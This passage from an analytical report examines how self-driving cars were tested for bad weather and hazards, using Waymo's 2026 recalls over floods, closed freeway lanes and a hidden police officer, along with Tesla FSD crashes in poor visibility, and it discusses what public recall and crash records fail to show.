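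A correct warning can still come too late. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second and, by the stopping-distance formula Vassilev and colleagues used, needs about 81 metres to stop on a dry road if the driver reacts within one second. The warning therefore has to come at least 2.9 seconds before impact. A driver who has been letting the car drive will probably need more warning.

Testers could measure a car's low-visibility warnings in a fog chamber by thickening the fog until visibility fell below a set limit, timing the warning, and repeating the run in clear air to count false warnings. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar timings of how long the software takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. ADAC's trial in the weather hall came close to this test, since it recorded whether cars warned the driver.

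Ordinary accuracy tests would still have been relevant to the Tesla crashes. Where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, both its perception and its monitoring had failed. Either a better detector or a timely warning might have been enough to prevent the crash.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi without passengers reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The Next Web (2026) reports that the incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that nobody was hurt.

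In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that one of its cars "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo defines the defect as the possibility that its cars will slow but not stop when they detect such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all Waymo's own. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* refers to "some" vehicles that drove into floods, but the filing describes only one.

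Waymo responded the same day by restricting when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to its maps. This made the cars less likely to encounter floods but did not change how they behaved when they reached one. In May, NHTSA reminded Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that it still had to describe the final remedy.

The restrictions soon proved insufficient. Later that month, a Waymo in Atlanta ended up in water almost as high as its headlights, and Waymo suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). This was more likely a failure of the restrictions than of a software fix, although some press accounts describe it as the latter. The restrictions can work only if Waymo predicts where water will collect.

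On 18 November 2026, San Francisco had 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had been following the storm for hours and had already taken some cars off the road. At least five still got stuck in flooded streets, according to the city's mayor, cited in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo suspended service at about 11 a.m. One passenger's car stood in a flooded junction for half an hour before remote operators moved it to the right-hand lane.

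At least one of these cars stopped before the worst of the water. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of a spouting manhole and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other drivers. Stopping was much safer than driving into deep water, but it could still cause harm because emergency vehicles needed the road that day.

Five days later, as more storms approached, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service, in effect removing flooding from its operational design domain for a few days. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

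### Perception or decision

By Waymo's description, the San Antonio car's software had detected the water, so the fault seems to be in the decision to drive on. The car would have received full marks on a test that scored only detection. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their simulator.

But the word "potentially" could also be consistent with a perception failure. A puddle and a deep flood can have the same flat, shiny surface, and neither a camera nor a lidar can measure the depth of muddy water from above. The software may have detected the water but not its depth. Waymo gave no cause in the filing.

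When a car can't tell how deep the water is, whether it should stop depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that driving into a deep flood is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly on a quiet street. The car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep is above about 1%. On a fast road, a sudden stop may cause a rear-end crash. If that makes a needless stop ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 10%, and the car will drive into some floods that it would have avoided on a quiet street. This trade-off could explain why the defect concerned faster roads, though Waymo hasn't confirmed it.

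Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by rerunning the approach to the flood in a simulator and giving the planning software the true depth. If the car still drove in, the decision rule was wrong. If it stopped, the rule was adequate but the car had lacked a good estimate of depth, so Waymo would need better sensing or a rule that treats unknown depth as dangerous.

Few of the tests in earlier sections would have checked whether a vehicle can tell when water is too deep to drive through. They mostly use fog, rain, snow and darkness, which make things harder to detect. Deep water is easy to detect, but the danger it poses is hard to judge. WildDash comes closest, with a category for anything that covers the road, but it scores how well a network labels the image, not the decision whether to drive on.

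### How Waymo tests for weather

Waymo published an account of its methods six months before the San Antonio incident. In Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company reports that its system already handles rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and explains how it is preparing for snow. It combines three kinds of test:

- driving on real roads, including tens of thousands of miles in snowy places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula
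- closed courses, where it can make a car lose traction on ice
- simulation, which it uses for rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans

Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, with heated and self-cleaning sensors. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road, and slows the car when it detects poor grip. Waymo also sets rules for when its cars may operate in each city. Hunt (2026) reports that the company kept testing through the following winter in six locations, including New York, Denver and Detroit.

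Waymo's programme is sensible and covers most of the field's methods. But the company's blog post gives no pass rates or numbers of test cases, and it doesn't mention flooded roads, which are not an unusual hazard in Texas. Waymo may have tested for them anyway, since a blog post is not a full list of tests.

Waymo's general safety record is better documented. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians over 170 million driverless miles, according to the company's own data. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars injured nobody.

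These figures are good evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about floods. Suppose 0.01% of the miles, or 17,000, were on flooded roads and nobody was injured on them. The true injury rate there could still be as high as one per 5,700 miles, at 95% confidence. The real number of flooded miles may well be lower, because Waymo tries to keep its cars away from floods.

### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

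Waymo's other recalls of 2026 show similar failures without bad weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. In May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a perception failure and the second a decision failure, but the filing does not include the number of cars affected by each.

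Waymo finished updating the software by 29 June and went back to the freeways, but its cars later entered closed freeway lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November and said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

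Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car recognised an officer's signal and stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. No test on single images could reveal this mistake, because it depends on what the software retains from a few seconds earlier.

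Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 as the number of vehicles in the November recalls.

| Recall | Vehicles | Incidents described | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded fast roads, May | 3,791 | 1 | Restrictions first; software still in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | 13 | Software update, finished 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
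| Police hand signals, November | 4,488 | 1 | Software update, finished 6 November |

The vehicle counts reflect the size of the fleet, not the number of failures, because every car with the same software has the same defect. The June figure covers only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

The repeated closures illustrate the risk of fixing failures one at a time. An update can prepare a car for the closures that engineers have studied but not for a different arrangement of cones. Something similar may have happened with school buses. NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it.

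### Which conditions were on a list

We can sort the conditions in these cases into listed, adversarial and unmodelled ones.

| Case | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla in glare, fog and dust | Listed | Test suites include all three, and Tesla had software to detect a degraded view |
| Waymo on flooded roads | Listed | The software detected dangerous water and slowed down, so someone had planned for it |
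| Waymo in closed freeway lanes | Listed | Closures are routine, and by the autumn Waymo had already issued one recall for them |
| Waymo and the hidden officer | Probably unmodelled | The car obeyed hand signals, but apparently nobody had planned for an officer who disappears from view |

None of these cases is adversarial, because the glare, water and cones were there for reasons unrelated to the software and nobody was looking for a way to defeat it.

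Most of these conditions would be on a good checklist, but the systems failed in ways that fewer tests measure. They did not detect that their view was poor, kept driving after detecting a danger, or dropped an instruction when its source disappeared. This is a reason to run more closed-loop tests in familiar hard conditions as well as to look for stranger ones.

Four cases are a small sample, though, and the class a failure falls into depends partly on how we describe it. Waymo's list included "flood", but it may not have included "flood of unknown depth on a fast road". Any failure becomes unmodelled if we describe it in enough detail. Recall filings also tend to use general descriptions, because a company has to define the defect broadly enough to cover other cars that have it.

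### What the records leave out

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from nine crashes without knowing how far FSD has driven in poor visibility. The rate would be one crash per million miles if FSD had driven 9 million miles in fog, glare and dust, but only a tenth of that if it had driven 90 million. Human drivers also crash more often in fog, so a fair comparison needs their rate in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a complete answer won't show how far FSD has driven in poor visibility.

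The count of nine crashes may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the regulator believes could have led to under-reporting. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash under the federal crash-reporting order in June 2024. If a driver takes the wheel in time to prevent a crash, there is no crash to report, even though the software may have failed in the same way.

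The number of incidents can also mislead by overstating the evidence. Waymo's 13 construction-zone events happened on only three days, with five cars on one day and seven on another. All the cars ran the same software, and those seven entered freeway lanes in one region. The 13 events may provide little more information than three independent failures would.

Public records also show little of what the companies tested before a failure. The San Antonio filing doesn't show whether Waymo had tested its cars on flooded fast roads. If it had and the cars passed, the tests were unrealistic and Waymo should improve them. If it hadn't, its list of test conditions was incomplete. NHTSA has asked Tesla for every test related to its alleged defect, including planned ones, which could answer the same question about Tesla. But Tesla can ask the regulator to keep its answers confidential, and the public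 may never learn more about "Radar Saves Us" than its title.
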